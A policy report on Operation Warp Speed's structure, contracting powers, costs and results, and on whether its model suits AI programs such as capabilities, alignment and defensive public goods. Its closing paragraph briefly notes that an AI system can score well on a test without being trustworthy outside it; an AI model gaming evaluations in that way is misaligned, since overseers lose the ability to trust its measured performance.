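# Operation Warp Speed as a model for fast government AI programs

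## What was Operation Warp Speed, who ran it, and under what powers?

Operation Warp Speed was a US government program of 2020 and early 2021 that paid companies to develop and manufacture several COVID-19 vaccines at once. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Department of Defense ran it jointly. Writers at think tanks and in progress studies, a movement that studies what speeds up scientific and economic progress, have since cited it as proof that the US government can still move fast, and some of them want an equivalent for artificial intelligence. Whether that makes sense depends a good deal on how the program worked in practice and how much of it already existed before it was named.

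The government announced the program on 15 May 2020. HHS's *Explaining Operation Warp Speed* gave the goal as 300 million doses of safe and effective vaccine, with the first doses available by January 2021. Many informed observers thought the deadline impossible. Developing a vaccine generally takes ten years or more, according to *Operation Warp Speed Contracts for COVID-19 Vaccines and Ancillary Vaccination Materials* (2021), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress. The program backed six vaccine candidates, from Moderna, Pfizer (with BioNTech), AstraZeneca, Janssen (part of Johnson & Johnson), Novavax and Sanofi (with GSK). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the use of the Moderna and Pfizer vaccines in December 2020.

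The new Biden administration dropped the name Operation Warp Speed on 20 January 2021, about eight months after the launch, but the partnership continued until 31 December 2021. The two departments had extended their founding agreement two weeks before it was due to expire on 31 January. In April, the partnership became the Countermeasures Acceleration Group.

### What it cost

Published funding figures range from about $10 billion to about $30 billion, mostly because they were counted at different dates. The lowest figure is what Congress had directed to the effort by its launch. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reported in *Operation Warp Speed* (2021) that the two departments had obligated (legally committed) about $13 billion by 31 December 2020.

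Most accounts use the figure of $18 billion, which comes from the Congressional Research Service's list of contracts as of 1 March 2021. The vaccine awards on that list total a little over $18 billion at face value. Two weeks later, GAO's *Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021) put obligations at $20 billion or more. GAO's *HHS and DOD Transitioned Vaccine Responsibilities to HHS* (2022) reported a total of at least $29.8 billion by the end of September 2021. The later totals include extra doses that the government bought during 2021 by exercising options in earlier contracts. Roughly $13 billion was committed while the program still had its name, and the total for the whole partnership was close to $30 billion. Anyone comparing the program's cost with its benefits should say which of these two figures they are using.

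### Who gave the orders

The two departments set up the partnership in a memorandum of understanding in June 2020. Their secretaries, Alex Azar at HHS and Mark Esper at Defense, co-chaired the partnership. Under them, Moncef Slaoui, a former head of vaccines at GlaxoSmithKline, led the science as chief advisor, and Army general Gustave Perna was chief operating officer, responsible for supply, production and delivery. The designers modeled this pairing of a scientist with a general on the Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb. *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*, an economic study of the program's design by D'Souza, Hoyt and colleagues, says that Slaoui and Perna did not need permission for most decisions about running the program.

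Operation Warp Speed had a short chain of command. Its leaders reported to Jared Kushner, senior adviser to President Trump, who reported to the president. Its board, made up of White House staff and officials from several departments, could make decisions without White House clearance. This description comes from *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023), a report by the Institute for Progress, a think tank. The report draws on interviews with staff and on a book by Paul Mango, one of the program's leaders, so it may make the program seem more orderly than it was.

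Lower down, each product had its own coordination team, with specialists in science, manufacturing and contracting from across the government. HHS officials led all six vaccine teams. In the autumn of 2020, each team met its company every day to work out what was delaying it and which office could fix the problem. Agencies had to inform the team leader before contacting a manufacturer, so that companies would in theory deal with a coordinated government rather than a dozen separate agencies. Only FDA was exempt, because it had to judge the products the others were trying to speed up. The leaders also discouraged people from mentioning in meetings which agency they came from.

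The program also posted officers from the Army, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and HHS's biomedical development agency, BARDA, inside vaccine factories. These "persons in plants" sent back daily reports on shortages and breakdowns. When two factories could not hire quality-control staff quickly enough, the program asked for 16 Defense Department personnel to fill in until the companies found their own.

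GAO's audits, however, found some coordination problems. Representatives of two vaccine companies told GAO that early on they had to report the same information several times to different agencies and were unsure who in the government was responsible for decisions, though they said this improved. GAO also examined the master schedule, which was supposed to link hundreds of tasks across all the vaccines. As of June 2021, about 41 percent of the unfinished tasks had no logical link to any other. The start of one large clinical trial could have slipped by 667 days before the schedule showed any delay to the vaccine. The schedule may have been better in 2020, but it seems more likely that coordination happened through the daily meetings and that the master schedule mattered less than admirers of military planning suppose.

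### What each department lacked

HHS had the scientific expertise, and NIH staff worked with several companies on their trials, found clinics to run them and recruited volunteers. But HHS didn't have enough people who knew how to buy and move supplies on this scale. Its senior contracting officials told GAO that the pandemic had overwhelmed their staff, in both numbers and expertise. HHS also had the legal power to sign flexible agreements with companies for advanced research and development, but not for production.

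The Defense Department had the authority and the contracting officers to sign production agreements. Its logisticians delivered protective equipment to trial sites and set up trailers where clinics ran out of room, while the Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction at the factories. But the department had little standing in vaccine science. Officials from Defense and the Department of Health and Human Services told GAO that the program had needed both departments.

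Azar's account suggests that HHS and the Defense Department worked together so readily because he and Esper were good friends. He gave the account at a 2023 conference, and the policy newsletter Statecraft published it as *How to Replicate Operation Warp Speed*. Azar called HHS the "JV" cabinet, meaning the junior team, and said a defense secretary does not normally take a weekend call from its head. Esper took his call and told him, "you have the entire Department of Defense at your disposal." Azar doubts that Donald Rumsfeld, an earlier defense secretary, would have said that.

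Azar's second condition was money that Congress had already appropriated. After Congress approved about $2 trillion in COVID relief, Azar could tell the people designing the program to "take money off the table". He thinks a new request would have failed because the White House budget office would have blocked it at the start, expecting legislators to add other spending to a $26 billion bill until it reached half a trillion. In about 2005, when officials feared a flu pandemic, Azar had tried and failed to get $7.1 billion through Congress, even though he was working directly with its leaders.

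Azar is the only source for how much the friendship mattered, and people who take part in a success tend to credit their relationships. But Azar also concludes that a lasting system can't depend on the next defense secretary being as generous. There is better evidence that HHS relied on Defense for the practical work. When Defense was handing over its duties at the end of 2021, GAO found that HHS had no strategy for filling staff gaps in four areas. One was supply, production and distribution, where none of the work had been transferred as of 1 December. Azar would not have tried to build that capacity inside HHS, believing that logisticians need regular practice to stay good at their work and that the military provides it.

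### Other Transaction Authority

Federal agencies normally buy goods and services under the Federal Acquisition Regulation. Companies that do not usually sell to the government dislike these rules, partly because they may have to set up a special accounting system and partly because they fear losing rights to their inventions. Other Transaction Authority, which an agency has only if Congress has granted it, lets the agency sign research, prototype and production agreements outside those rules. The two sides can then negotiate payments, patents and the right to cancel as they like, starting from what GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) calls a "blank sheet of paper".

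Defense Department prototype agreements still face some checks. Those expected to cost more than $500 million need written approval from an under secretary and 30 days' notice to Congress. The CARES Act, the main relief law of March 2020, allowed more junior officials to approve these agreements and Congress to be notified afterwards. The Army's five vaccine agreements used both exemptions.

HHS and the Army signed seven vaccine agreements under this authority, worth $8.9 billion in total. For the six that answered a pandemic solicitation, the median time from solicitation to award was 54 days. GAO had earlier found medians of about nine months for 129 contracts related to weapon systems and nearly ten months for 11 Defense prototype agreements signed under the same authority before the pandemic. The prototype agreements suggest that the authority alone does not make awards fast, though these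 samples are small and GAO does not treat them as representative.

By 2020 the Army also had basic terms to build on, because four of its agreements were additions to an umbrella agreement it had signed in 2016 with a group of medical and defense companies. Three let the companies start work before the two sides had settled matters such as total cost, which took another two to five months. The authority was not indispensable, since Moderna, which made one of the first two vaccines, worked under ordinary procurement contracts worth $5.3 billion. Pfizer's first 100 million doses legally counted as a "prototype", but the Army bought 200 million more under ordinary contracts as well, for $4 billion.

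The main complaint about these agreements is secrecy. The Army routed its umbrella agreement through Advanced Technology International (ATI), a firm that manages groups of contractors for the government. The public spending database therefore listed ATI as the recipient of $7.2 billion, although almost all of the money went to five drug companies that the entry did not name. Nextgov's *Watchdog* (2021) reported that nearly 60 percent of the pandemic money spent in this "opaque" way had been "funneled" through one company. ATI replied that the database made it look as if the firm kept billions, when the government chooses who gets each award and how much. GAO's figures support ATI on how much it kept. The firm's share was about 0.12 percent, or less than $9 million, and it had waived its fixed fee for COVID-19 work.

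That answers the suspicion of profiteering, but it is less helpful to a citizen who wants to know what the government agreed to. The campaign group Knowledge Ecology International collects the contracts on a web page, *United States of America*, which is still a place to look for "less redacted versions". GAO also found that the departments had failed to label at least $1.6 billion of these agreements properly as COVID-related.

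### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put a priority rating on an order, which the supplier must then fill ahead of unrated orders if it cannot deliver them all on time. Officials told GAO that by December 2020 they had placed ratings on 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies. One company used its priority to get lipids, bags and filters. Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, credits the program's first priority-rated contracts with hundreds of millions of doses by early 2021.

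A rating moves one buyer up the queue and others down. Gregory Gillette, the program's senior counsel, told DVIDS, the military's news service, that officials approved a rating only once they understood its "second and third order effects". He also said they made sure that companies with customers all over the world used the ratings only for US government orders. Those orders could still delay the orders of foreign customers. The Defense staff inside the program did not think the effects at home were negligible either. In their handbook for newcomers, which GAO cites, they warned that the act is "not a miracle solution" and gave the example of the plants that seal vaccines into sterile vials. There were too few of these plants before the pandemic, and using them for the vaccines left less capacity for other life-saving medicines.

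Ratings do not add supply, either. In early 2021, one vaccine factory was waiting four to twelve weeks for materials that used to ship within a week. FreightWaves, a logistics news site, linked these delays to the program's spending, which put more than $18 billion into developing and buying vaccines, $1.5 billion into contract factories, and much less into the equipment and supplies the factories needed. If that is right, some of the queue-jumping made up for capacity that nobody had paid to build in time.

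### Emergency Use Authorization

Before a company can sell a vaccine in the United States, FDA must normally review the trials and manufacturing process in full and license the vaccine. If the HHS secretary has formally declared an emergency, FDA can instead issue an Emergency Use Authorization for an unlicensed product. The legal standard is lower. FDA must find it reasonable to believe that the vaccine may be effective, and the known and potential benefits must outweigh the known and potential risks. For COVID-19 vaccines, FDA went beyond this minimum and asked for large phase 3 trials that showed safety and effectiveness in a "clear and compelling manner".

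The FDA issued emergency authorizations for Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December 2020, Moderna's on 18 December and Janssen's on 27 February 2021. Pfizer's received a full license on 23 August 2021, eight months after its authorization. That gap is a rough estimate of the time emergency authorization saved, but it is probably too high, since a license was less urgent once people could already get the vaccine.

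Azar recalls that critics called the program political from the day it launched. In the autumn of 2020, critics feared that the White House would push FDA into authorizing a vaccine before the presidential election on 3 November. The fear was reasonable, because the legal standard for authorization was low and the president wanted good news.

FDA's main defense against political pressure was a waiting period. GAO reports that the December authorizations drew on trials that had followed participants for about two months after vaccination. A requirement of that kind made an October decision very hard to reach, because the program had not expected any large trial to start before July, and each trial then had to enroll volunteers, give them two doses three or four weeks apart, and complete the follow-up. Both authorizations came more than five weeks after the election, too late to help the president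 who had wanted them, though the dates don't rule out that someone applied pressure.

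## How did the program save time, and how much of the success was its own?

Just under seven months passed between the program's launch and the authorization of Pfizer's vaccine. Most of the time saved came from doing things at once that drug companies usually do one after another. GAO found that all the companies still collected initial safety and antibody data from a small number of volunteers before starting large trials, as they would have in normal times.

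### Six candidates at once

Most vaccine candidates fail, and fewer than 7 percent of those that start outside the drug industry are ever licensed, according to figures that D'Souza and colleagues cite. The program therefore backed six candidates, two for each of three technologies. Moderna and Pfizer used messenger RNA (mRNA), which instructs the body's cells to make a piece of the virus for the immune system to learn from. Janssen and AstraZeneca used a viral vector, a disabled virus that carries similar instructions. Novavax and Sanofi made the viral protein in a factory and added an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response.

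The spread across technologies mattered because candidates that share a technology tend to fail together. Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) estimated the odds for 20 leading candidates, using a model in which failure can happen at several levels. There may be no vaccine that works against COVID-19, a whole technology may be unsuitable, or one company's version of a sound technology may fail.

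D'Souza and colleagues use these odds to choose a portfolio of four candidates. The four with the best individual odds each had a 28.8 percent chance of success. If their failures were independent, the chance that all four would fail would be 0.712⁴, or 25.7 percent, leaving a 74.3 percent chance of at least one success. But three of the four used the same older method, injecting inactivated virus, and accounting for this lowers the chance of at least one success to 63.1 percent. Replacing one of those three with the best mRNA candidate raises it to 65.8 percent, even though the mRNA candidate had only a 21.6 percent chance on its own.

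Even a gain of 2.7 percentage points could be worth more than the whole partnership cost. One forecast put the pandemic's total harm to the United States at $16 trillion. If a vaccine could prevent only a tenth of that, the gain would be worth about $43 billion.

Companies might not produce this range of approaches on their own. Economic theory suggests that researchers crowd into the most promising approach, since each newcomer counts the business it takes from rivals as a gain. A government that wants at least one working vaccine, no matter which company makes it, has reason to pay for the less popular approaches.

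Trying the candidates one at a time and stopping at the first success would have cost less, but if each took a year, the fourth would have arrived after four years. The same reasoning suggests that the program was too small. Athey, Snyder and two other economists called in May 2020 for spending $70 billion on 15 to 20 candidates. They would still have considered the twentieth candidate worth buying, even though it adds only 0.2 percentage points in the model.

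### Building factories before the results

At-risk manufacturing means building capacity and making doses before anyone knows whether the product will be authorized. A drug company normally waits, because a production line for a failed vaccine is worth very little. It then has to build or convert a factory and show regulators that it meets their standards, which can take months or years. The program paid companies to do this during the trials. GAO reports that by January 2021, five of the six companies had begun commercial-scale manufacturing, though only two had an authorized vaccine.

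Other steps overlapped too. The program helped companies prepare their large phase 3 trials while they were still applying to start the small phase 1 trials. FDA let companies combine trial phases or run them concurrently, and do some animal studies alongside human trials. In one case FDA took two weeks to turn a letter into formal guidance, a process that usually takes a year.

At-risk manufacturing went badly wrong at a Baltimore plant owned by Emergent BioSolutions, a contract manufacturer. Nine days after the launch, the government awarded Emergent a $628 million contract to support production of the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines. In April 2020, BARDA had reported that the plant did not comply with manufacturing rules, and an FDA inspection had found that employees lacked training for their specific jobs and that the plant had poor safeguards against contamination. The administration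 recommended the plant to both vaccine companies anyway. These details come from *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis report written by Democratic congressional staff about a contract signed under a Republican president. The report has an obvious political slant but relies heavily on the companies' own emails and audits.

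In June 2020, the FDA told Emergent that it was not ready for commercial production. The company's head of manufacturing agreed in private, writing of its quality systems that "room to improve is a huge understatement." Production began in late July, before all the problems were fixed. In March 2021, Emergent notified HHS that it had contaminated millions of doses. FDAnews' *Emergent Hid Quality Problems With COVID-19 Vaccines, New Report Shows* puts the number at 15 million. The Biden administration stopped production from April to July.

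The final losses were far larger. By August 2022, the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis (2022) counted 525 million wasted doses, including 135 million that Emergent had made after production resumed. But the FDA released more than 180 million doses made before the pause.

Defenders of at-risk manufacturing accept that some doses will be wasted because vaccines fail their trials. Janssen's vaccine worked, but poor cleaning at the factory spoiled doses, and that waste saved no time. Inspectors had described the factory's problems before the contract was signed. Officials may not have had a better plant to choose, though. Slaoui, the program's scientific head, told Science (2021) that manufacturing had been the hardest part of the job and that every recent outbreak had brought the same problem, a lack of idle vaccine factories.

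### Paying for attempts and paying for success

The program paid companies in two ways. Push funding covered costs such as research and construction, whether or not the vaccine succeeded. Pull funding paid only for success, through advance purchase agreements, which were contracts to buy a set number of doses at a set price if the FDA authorized the vaccine.

Ordinary sales would have given companies too little reason to hurry. One estimate, which its makers considered conservative, put the value to the world of early capacity to vaccinate one person at $5,800, but the United States paid at most $40 for a full course. A company would also have received about the same price for a vaccine delivered a year later.

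Large rewards for success can fix this, but they are an expensive way to get several companies to try. D'Souza and colleagues illustrated this in a conference draft with an example of five companies, which they reduced to two in the published version. In the draft's example, each company must spend $1 billion, and their chances of success are 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent. The company with a 10 percent chance will take part only if success pays $10 billion. If the government offers everyone the same terms, it must therefore offer all five that amount. On average 1.5 of them will succeed, so the expected bill is $15 billion.

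Paying every company's costs instead would come to $5 billion. A mixed scheme could cover 85 percent of each company's costs and leave it to risk the remaining $150 million. The weakest company would then need a reward of only $1.5 billion.

| Scheme | Paid up front | Reward per success | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull only | nothing | $10 billion | $15 billion |
| Push only | $5 billion | nothing | $5 billion |
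| 85% push, 15% pull | $4.25 billion | $1.5 billion | $6.5 billion |

The published version has no mixed scheme. It uses two companies, with odds of 50 and 10 percent, and gives the same three-to-one ratio between pull ($6 billion) and push ($2 billion).

Push looks best in this example only because the example assumes that the government knows which companies are serious and what they really spend. In practice, the government may fund scientists' pet projects or pay for overheads from other parts of the business. The mixed scheme costs $1.5 billion more but gives some protection against this, because every company that fails loses money.

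Push funding was also the easier way to get companies to move quickly. The government could tell a company to build early and pay the bill. To get the same result, a purchase contract would have needed penalties for late delivery, and most companies could not have accepted a penalty that matched the harm from a delay in a pandemic.

Pull funding also requires the buyer to define success in advance (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026, *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms*). If the definition is vague, the buyer can claim that the product fell short and refuse to pay, and companies that expect this will invest less. The vaccine contracts avoided the problem because payment depended on a decision by FDA, which published what it expected from the trials.

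Moderna and Pfizer show why the program did not offer every company the same deal. Moderna was small and might not have been able to raise enough money quickly for large trials and factories. It took development money as well as a purchase contract. Pfizer could fund this work itself. It turned down development funding at the start and took only a purchase contract, so the US government would have owed it nothing for the doses if its vaccine had failed.

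### What the vaccines achieved, and what the program added

Steele and colleagues, whose study D'Souza and colleagues cite, estimated that the vaccines prevented 235,000 deaths and 1.6 million hospitalizations in the United States in their first ten months. At the government's official value of $11.3 million per life, preventing the deaths alone was worth $2.7 trillion. An earlier estimate by Gupta and colleagues, which D'Souza and colleagues have also used, was 140,000 deaths prevented over a shorter period.

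Such numbers measure the effect of the vaccines, although admirers of Operation Warp Speed often quote them as the program's results. They compare the United States with vaccines to the United States without any. COVID-19 vaccines would almost certainly have existed eventually without the program, since the first clinical trials had begun by the end of March 2020, well before it started. The program's own contribution was the time it saved and the extra doses that were ready sooner.

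There is no good measurement of how much time the program saved. The nearest thing is a calculation, from a model by Ahuja and colleagues, that at-risk investment prevented $390 billion of harm in the United States if it made the program's capacity available three months earlier. The three months is an assumption, and several of the economists who built the model had publicly urged the government to spend more. Even so, if the benefit built up evenly over the three months, speeding up the vaccines by one week would have repaid the partnership's full cost of about $30 billion, and it is hard to believe that the partnership saved less time than that.

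So the program was very probably worth the money. It is harder to say how much of the success was due to the program, and several of the objections to crediting it are good.

The economist Alex Tabarrok, who supported the program from the beginning, points out in Marginal Revolution's *What Operation Warp Speed Did, Didn’t and Can’t Do* that it produced no scientific discoveries. The ideas behind mRNA vaccines took decades to develop, with funding from both governments and private investors. BioNTech hired Katalin Karikó, one of the central researchers, when she could not get university or government funding. D'Souza and colleagues agree that the program could not have kept to its schedule without earlier public research on coronaviruses and on delivering mRNA into cells. This limits how much of the success can be credited to the program, but it doesn't weaken the claim that the program saved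 time, because producing a hundred million doses takes much more than knowing how to make a vaccine.

Pfizer's vaccine, the first to market, is harder for the program's admirers to explain. American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed* calls the program a triumph of industrial policy. Scott Lincicome and Huan Zhu, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, reply that Pfizer's vaccine disproves this. Econlib's *Lincicome on Industrial Policy* quotes their argument that BioNTech, a German company, had worked on mRNA vaccines for years and teamed up with Pfizer months before the program started. Conversable Economist's *Was Vaccine Development an Example of Successful Industrial Policy* (2021) questions whether the program was industrial policy at all, since it was a narrow effort to make one product and did not transform any industry.

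Lincicome and Zhu seem to be right that Pfizer would probably have had a vaccine at about the same time without the program. Pfizer started work before it had a purchase order, though the order did remove the risk that the disease would disappear and leave the company with a vaccine nobody wanted, as had sometimes happened in earlier outbreaks. The program deserves more credit for Moderna's vaccine, which was authorized only a week after Pfizer's, and for the volume of doses. Without Moderna, vaccination might have begun on the same day in December, but with far fewer doses to follow.

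Luck also played a part. Tabarrok notes that the bet on Sanofi and GSK failed and that Novavax was at best a modest success. Athey and colleagues estimated that even the best portfolio of six had about a one in four chance of producing no successful vaccine, and the program's own six were probably no better. Nearly all of the program's success came to depend on mRNA, which had never yielded a licensed vaccine and which some experts had given almost no chance. Janssen's vaccine also won authorization, but rare side effects later restricted its use. None of this counts against building a portfolio, since the purpose of one is to raise the chance that at least one vaccine works, but a single success is weak evidence that the next program of this kind would work.

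The government's COVID tests and treatments offer a rough comparison with the vaccines. It also backed several of these products at once and paid for some manufacturing in advance, but with smaller budgets and looser management, and the results were more mixed. The testing program eventually helped make 840 million tests available, but the United States had started slowly, and new variants soon weakened the antibody treatments. These results fit the view that money and coordination made a difference for the vaccines, but vaccines may equally have been the easier problem.

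### From the factory to the arm

By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses. GAO compares this with the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna together had agreed to supply by 31 March. They had delivered about a third of those doses in almost half of the time between the first authorization and the deadline. Production usually speeds up as new production lines become established, so the companies had not yet broken their contracts, but the total was far below the program's goal of 300 million doses.

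Getting the doses into people was going worse. In late January, Science reported that states had received 41 million doses and used about half of them. Slaoui blamed overwhelmed local health systems. He thought the program's job ended with delivering vaccine to the vaccination sites. In Bloomberg's *Slow Vaccine Campaign Remains a ‘Puzzle’ to Ex-Warp Speed Chief*, he said the program had assumed these sites would be ready, and that nobody had told it otherwise.

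Vanity Fair's reporting, reposted in Hot Air's *How the COVID vaccine rollout was hobbled by turf wars* (2021), contradicts him. The magazine reported that federal officials turned down states' urgent requests for federal money and staff to give the shots. Its sources said that General Perna judged success mainly by whether vaccine shipped within 24 hours of authorization and whether deliveries then stayed regular. Both men described a program that had defined its task as supplying doses, and by that standard the shipping went well. Slaoui acknowledged that this standard was not enough. "Overall, we're failing," he told Science, "because the objective is to immunize."

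Nobody had taken charge of persuading people to accept the vaccine, either. As the Biden administration prepared to take office, an expert interviewed by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health said that the country had never had a national communication strategy during the pandemic, and that each state was taking its own approach. The program's defenders can fairly answer that this was a job for other agencies, but the program had direct access to the White House and was well placed to notice that they weren't doing it.

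### How long it lasted

The partnership formally continued through 2021, but D'Souza and colleagues think the program lasted less than a year in its original form. Slaoui left in February 2021, and the work soon returned to ordinary bureaucratic procedures. The government struggled to organize new vaccines for later variants. D'Souza and colleagues see this as normal for emergency programs, since agencies and companies put up with exceptions to their usual rules because they expect them to be temporary.

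Well before the pandemic, while at GlaxoSmithKline, Slaoui had proposed a permanent factory that would work only on vaccines for possible outbreaks, with outside funders paying the running costs. The US government wasn't interested. In January 2021 he was making the case again, at $300 million to $500 million a year. By his figures, the pandemic was costing the country $23 billion a day.

Donald Trump's second administration later cut support for mRNA vaccines, the technology his first administration had put at the center of Operation Warp Speed. In August 2025, HHS announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects funded through BARDA and worth nearly $500 million. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., argued that these vaccines did not protect well against respiratory infections such as COVID-19 and flu.

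## What would an AI program copy from it, and does AI meet the conditions?

Most people who hold up Operation Warp Speed as a model are writing about state capacity, meaning a government's ability to carry out what it decides to do, and not about AI. Ezra Klein and Derek Thompson use the program this way in *Abundance* (2025), their book on why the United States builds so little. They argue that it shows officials can pick a goal, find the obstacles and remove them.

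In the Institute for Progress report of 2023, Arielle D'Souza identifies four features of Operation Warp Speed that other programs could reuse: a clear product to deliver, public money where the market is too weak, one strategy across all the agencies, and lighter regulation. She suggests a universal flu vaccine or a more resilient electrical grid, and does not mention AI. AI appears only as a research tool in the later economic study by D'Souza and colleagues, which she wrote with Alec Stapp, a co-founder of the Institute, and two academics. They asked the chatbot Claude 3.5 Sonnet for a list of large government projects with deadlines, then removed the ones that did not belong.

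The people who have studied the program most closely are among the most doubtful about copying it. D'Souza thinks the model would fail a cost-benefit test for most problems. Azar told Statecraft, the Institute's newsletter, that he worries because people think the program is replicable. On Marginal Revolution, Tabarrok calls the enthusiasm for an "OWS for X" overblown.

### Who wants a Warp Speed for AI

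Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, called for such a program in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). He wanted it to produce an AI system that could do machine-learning research well enough to fit ten years of progress into one. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, had called such a system AIR-10 and held a workshop with six forecasters and five policy experts on the government's role in building it. Laye concluded from the workshop that a government-run project was not feasible because the talent was in a few private companies. He wanted the government to define the goal and the tests for reaching it, fund a few risky projects, coordinate computing power and protect the companies from spies. He was "certain" that with this help AIR-10 would arrive within a year.

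Laye's list copies little of Operation Warp Speed. It describes a coordinating office with a research budget, but it has no purchase contracts and nothing like building factories before the trial results, which is how the program saved most of its time.

Josh Tyrangiel's 2024 column in The Washington Post is about using AI to remake the whole US government, rather than building AI. His examples range from food benefits to mental health care for veterans, according to KCTS 9's *Josh Tyrangiel*, a television interview about the column. The National Pulse's *WaPo*, a hostile summary, quotes his phrase "Warp Speeding entire agencies and functions". Tyrangiel's idea is in one way closer to Operation Warp Speed than Laye's, because it needs no invention. But officials could not count improvements to a tax agency the way they could count vaccine doses.

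The Institute's own AI papers mostly recommend Operation Warp Speed's tools without naming the program. In its advice to the White House, the Institute for Progress (2025) recommended using the Defense Production Act to get gas turbines and transformers to data centers sooner. It also recommended advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product if someone develops it, for research into how AI models work internally. The Institute for Progress's *Catalyzing a Golden Age* (2025) repeats the second proposal, with the Human Genome Project as the model. The Institute does name Operation Warp Speed in the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, a collection of AI project proposals, as an example of "defensive acceleration", or speeding up technologies that protect people. This use of the precedent is much narrower than Laye's.

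### What happened in Britain

Britain has already tried to copy its own COVID-19 vaccine program for AI. In April 2023 the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce with an initial £100 million, modelled on the Vaccine Taskforce that had bought Britain's vaccines. It was to report directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. The government said it wanted to build up national capabilities in large general-purpose models and spread safe ones through the economy and public services. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair in June. The Vaccine Taskforce had also been led by an investor, the venture capitalist Kate Bingham.

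Within seven months, the government had turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which tests the models that companies build and studies how to make them safer. It first renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, then made it the institute in November, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI risks. The institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025.

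The change was partly political, because worry about extreme risks from AI grew quickly that summer. The taskforce also had no equivalent of a vaccine to order. It kept the outside leader and the short reporting line to the prime minister, and used them to hire researchers and get access to companies' models. Those are real gains for a government, but they made it better at inspecting the technology, which was not the vaccine body's main job.

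### The tests for reuse

Azar's test for a Warp Speed program is whether the job is execution or discovery. In 2020 scientists already had over a hundred possible vaccines. They also knew that patients' own immune systems could defeat the virus, so a vaccine that imitated infection had a good chance of working. The remaining work was "brute force". Azar would back a Warp Speed for Alzheimer's disease once researchers knew what caused it and how to intervene, but they are still arguing about that. He also thinks the government should stay out if companies would do the work anyway, "because we will only get in the way of it."

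Tabarrok lists four conditions: known science, regulations the government can lift, large benefits to people other than the buyer, and people who are already highly motivated. He applies them to protecting the electrical grid from a solar storm. The engineering is known, conflicting local rules obstruct the work, and a working grid is worth far more to society than power companies earn from it, but he sees "not much" motivation.

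D'Souza and colleagues propose five conditions. The problem should be nationally important, be urgent, need unusual coordination, have a well-defined technological goal, and be one that the commercial market will not solve in time. To assess the goal, they use a nine-point scale with which the Defense Department and NASA rate a technology's maturity. They put mRNA vaccines at about 6 or 7 before the pandemic. If a technology rates much lower, a crash program has nothing to speed up. A wartime commission produced the first licensed American flu vaccine in under two years because the groundwork went back to the 1930s, while crash programs of the 1940s against anthrax and other poorly understood germs failed.

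The market test is the easiest to put in numbers. Early capacity for one vaccine course was worth $5,800 to the world, but the course sold for at most $40, so a company could collect less than 1 percent of the value it created by moving early. An Alzheimer's cure fails this test because it would be a blockbuster drug. Removing carbon dioxide from the air passes, since each ton emitted does about $190 of damage by the government's estimate, but without subsidies almost nobody has a commercial reason to pay to remove a ton.

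### Three possible AI programs

None of these writers drew up the tests with AI in mind, and the verdicts below are this report's own. The three candidates are a more capable general-purpose model, alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend), and defensive public goods. Defensive public goods have two columns in the table because patching public software and checking how others use their AI chips are quite different jobs. The table omits the test of national importance because all three candidates could plausibly pass it.

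| Test | More capable model | Alignment | Patched public software | Verification of AI use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Execution, not discovery | Partly | No | Mostly | Test equipment yes, methods no |
| Well-defined goal | No | No | Yes, for a fixed list of software | For some tasks |
| Market falls short | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Urgent | Disputed | Yes, if AI keeps advancing fast | Yes | Yes, if countries want agreements soon |
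| Needs unusual coordination | For power and sites | Some | Yes | Yes |
| Rules the government could lift | Permits | Few | Slow purchasing | Few |
| People already motivated | Very | Yes, but a small field | Mixed | Yes, but a tiny field |

**A more capable model** fails Azar's first question, because companies are already building one with their own money. Several have made it an explicit goal to build the automated researcher that Laye wanted. Fist, Khan and colleagues note in their 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, that OpenAI aims to have one by March 2028. The vaccine makers' problem was that they would earn little more from an early success than from a late one. AI companies have, if anything, the opposite problem, since being a few months ahead brings customers and investors.

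Laye's best argument is the race with China, because staying ahead benefits the country in a way that no customer pays for. That supports some government action, but not obviously a program like Warp Speed. Fist and colleagues put the American lead at about eight months and think policy might, in the best case, extend it to more than two years. They propose tighter export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, protection against theft, and measures to stop Chinese companies from training on the outputs of American models, none of which requires the government to pay for a better model.

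The case for public funding is stronger for alignment, but the Warp Speed model suits it less well. According to the foreword to *The Launch Sequence*, technical research on AI misuse and misalignment accounts for roughly $100 million a year in spending and 2 percent of published AI papers. Companies have commercial reasons to make models obey their users, but less reason to pay to prevent harm that would fall mostly on other people.

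For now, alignment looks a lot like Azar's Alzheimer's case, because nobody knows which approach will work or quite what a finished solution would look like. *Catalyzing a Golden Age* concedes that there is no consensus on methods in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. It therefore proposes prizes and purchase commitments, which don't require the government to choose a method in advance. But someone would still have to define success. The Human Genome Project, the paper's chosen precedent, had a clearly defined sequence to read and still took 13 years.

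AI itself could change this conclusion. Fist and colleagues report an experiment at Anthropic in which the company's models and two human researchers had about the same amount of time, five to seven days, to work on an open problem in AI safety. The models improved performance by 97 percent and the humans by 23 percent. If similar results hold across the field, money could buy large amounts of alignment research, and the job would become more like execution. But the experiment used a problem with a measurable score, and much of the difficulty in alignment is that a system can score well on a test without being trustworthy outside it.

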